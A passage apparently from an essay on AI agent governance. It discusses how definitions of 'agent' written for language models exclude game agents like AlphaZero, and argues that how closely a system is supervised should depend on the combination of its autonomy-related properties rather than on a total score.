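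Definitions written for language models can also exclude game agents, almost by accident. Lassiter and Bent quote Anthropic's definition of agents as systems in which language models direct their own processes and use of tools, which rules out AlphaZero however well it plans. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, quote a framework published by Singapore in January 2026, which describes agents as usually planning and acting over several steps to achieve a "user-defined goal". AlphaZero plans and acts over many steps, but its user can't define the goal. The framework describes this as a common feature, not a requirement, and acknowledges that there is no consensus on what an agent is.

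A system's combination of scores matters more for deciding how closely to supervise it than its total score or whether it crosses a threshold. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that full autonomy is undesirable unless a system's efficacy is wholly contained, its capabilities are limited and it is reliably aligned with human aims. AlphaZero doesn't need a person to approve each move, because a bad move can only lose a game. Giving the same freedom to an agent that can delete customer records would be much riskier, even if that agent's total score were lower.
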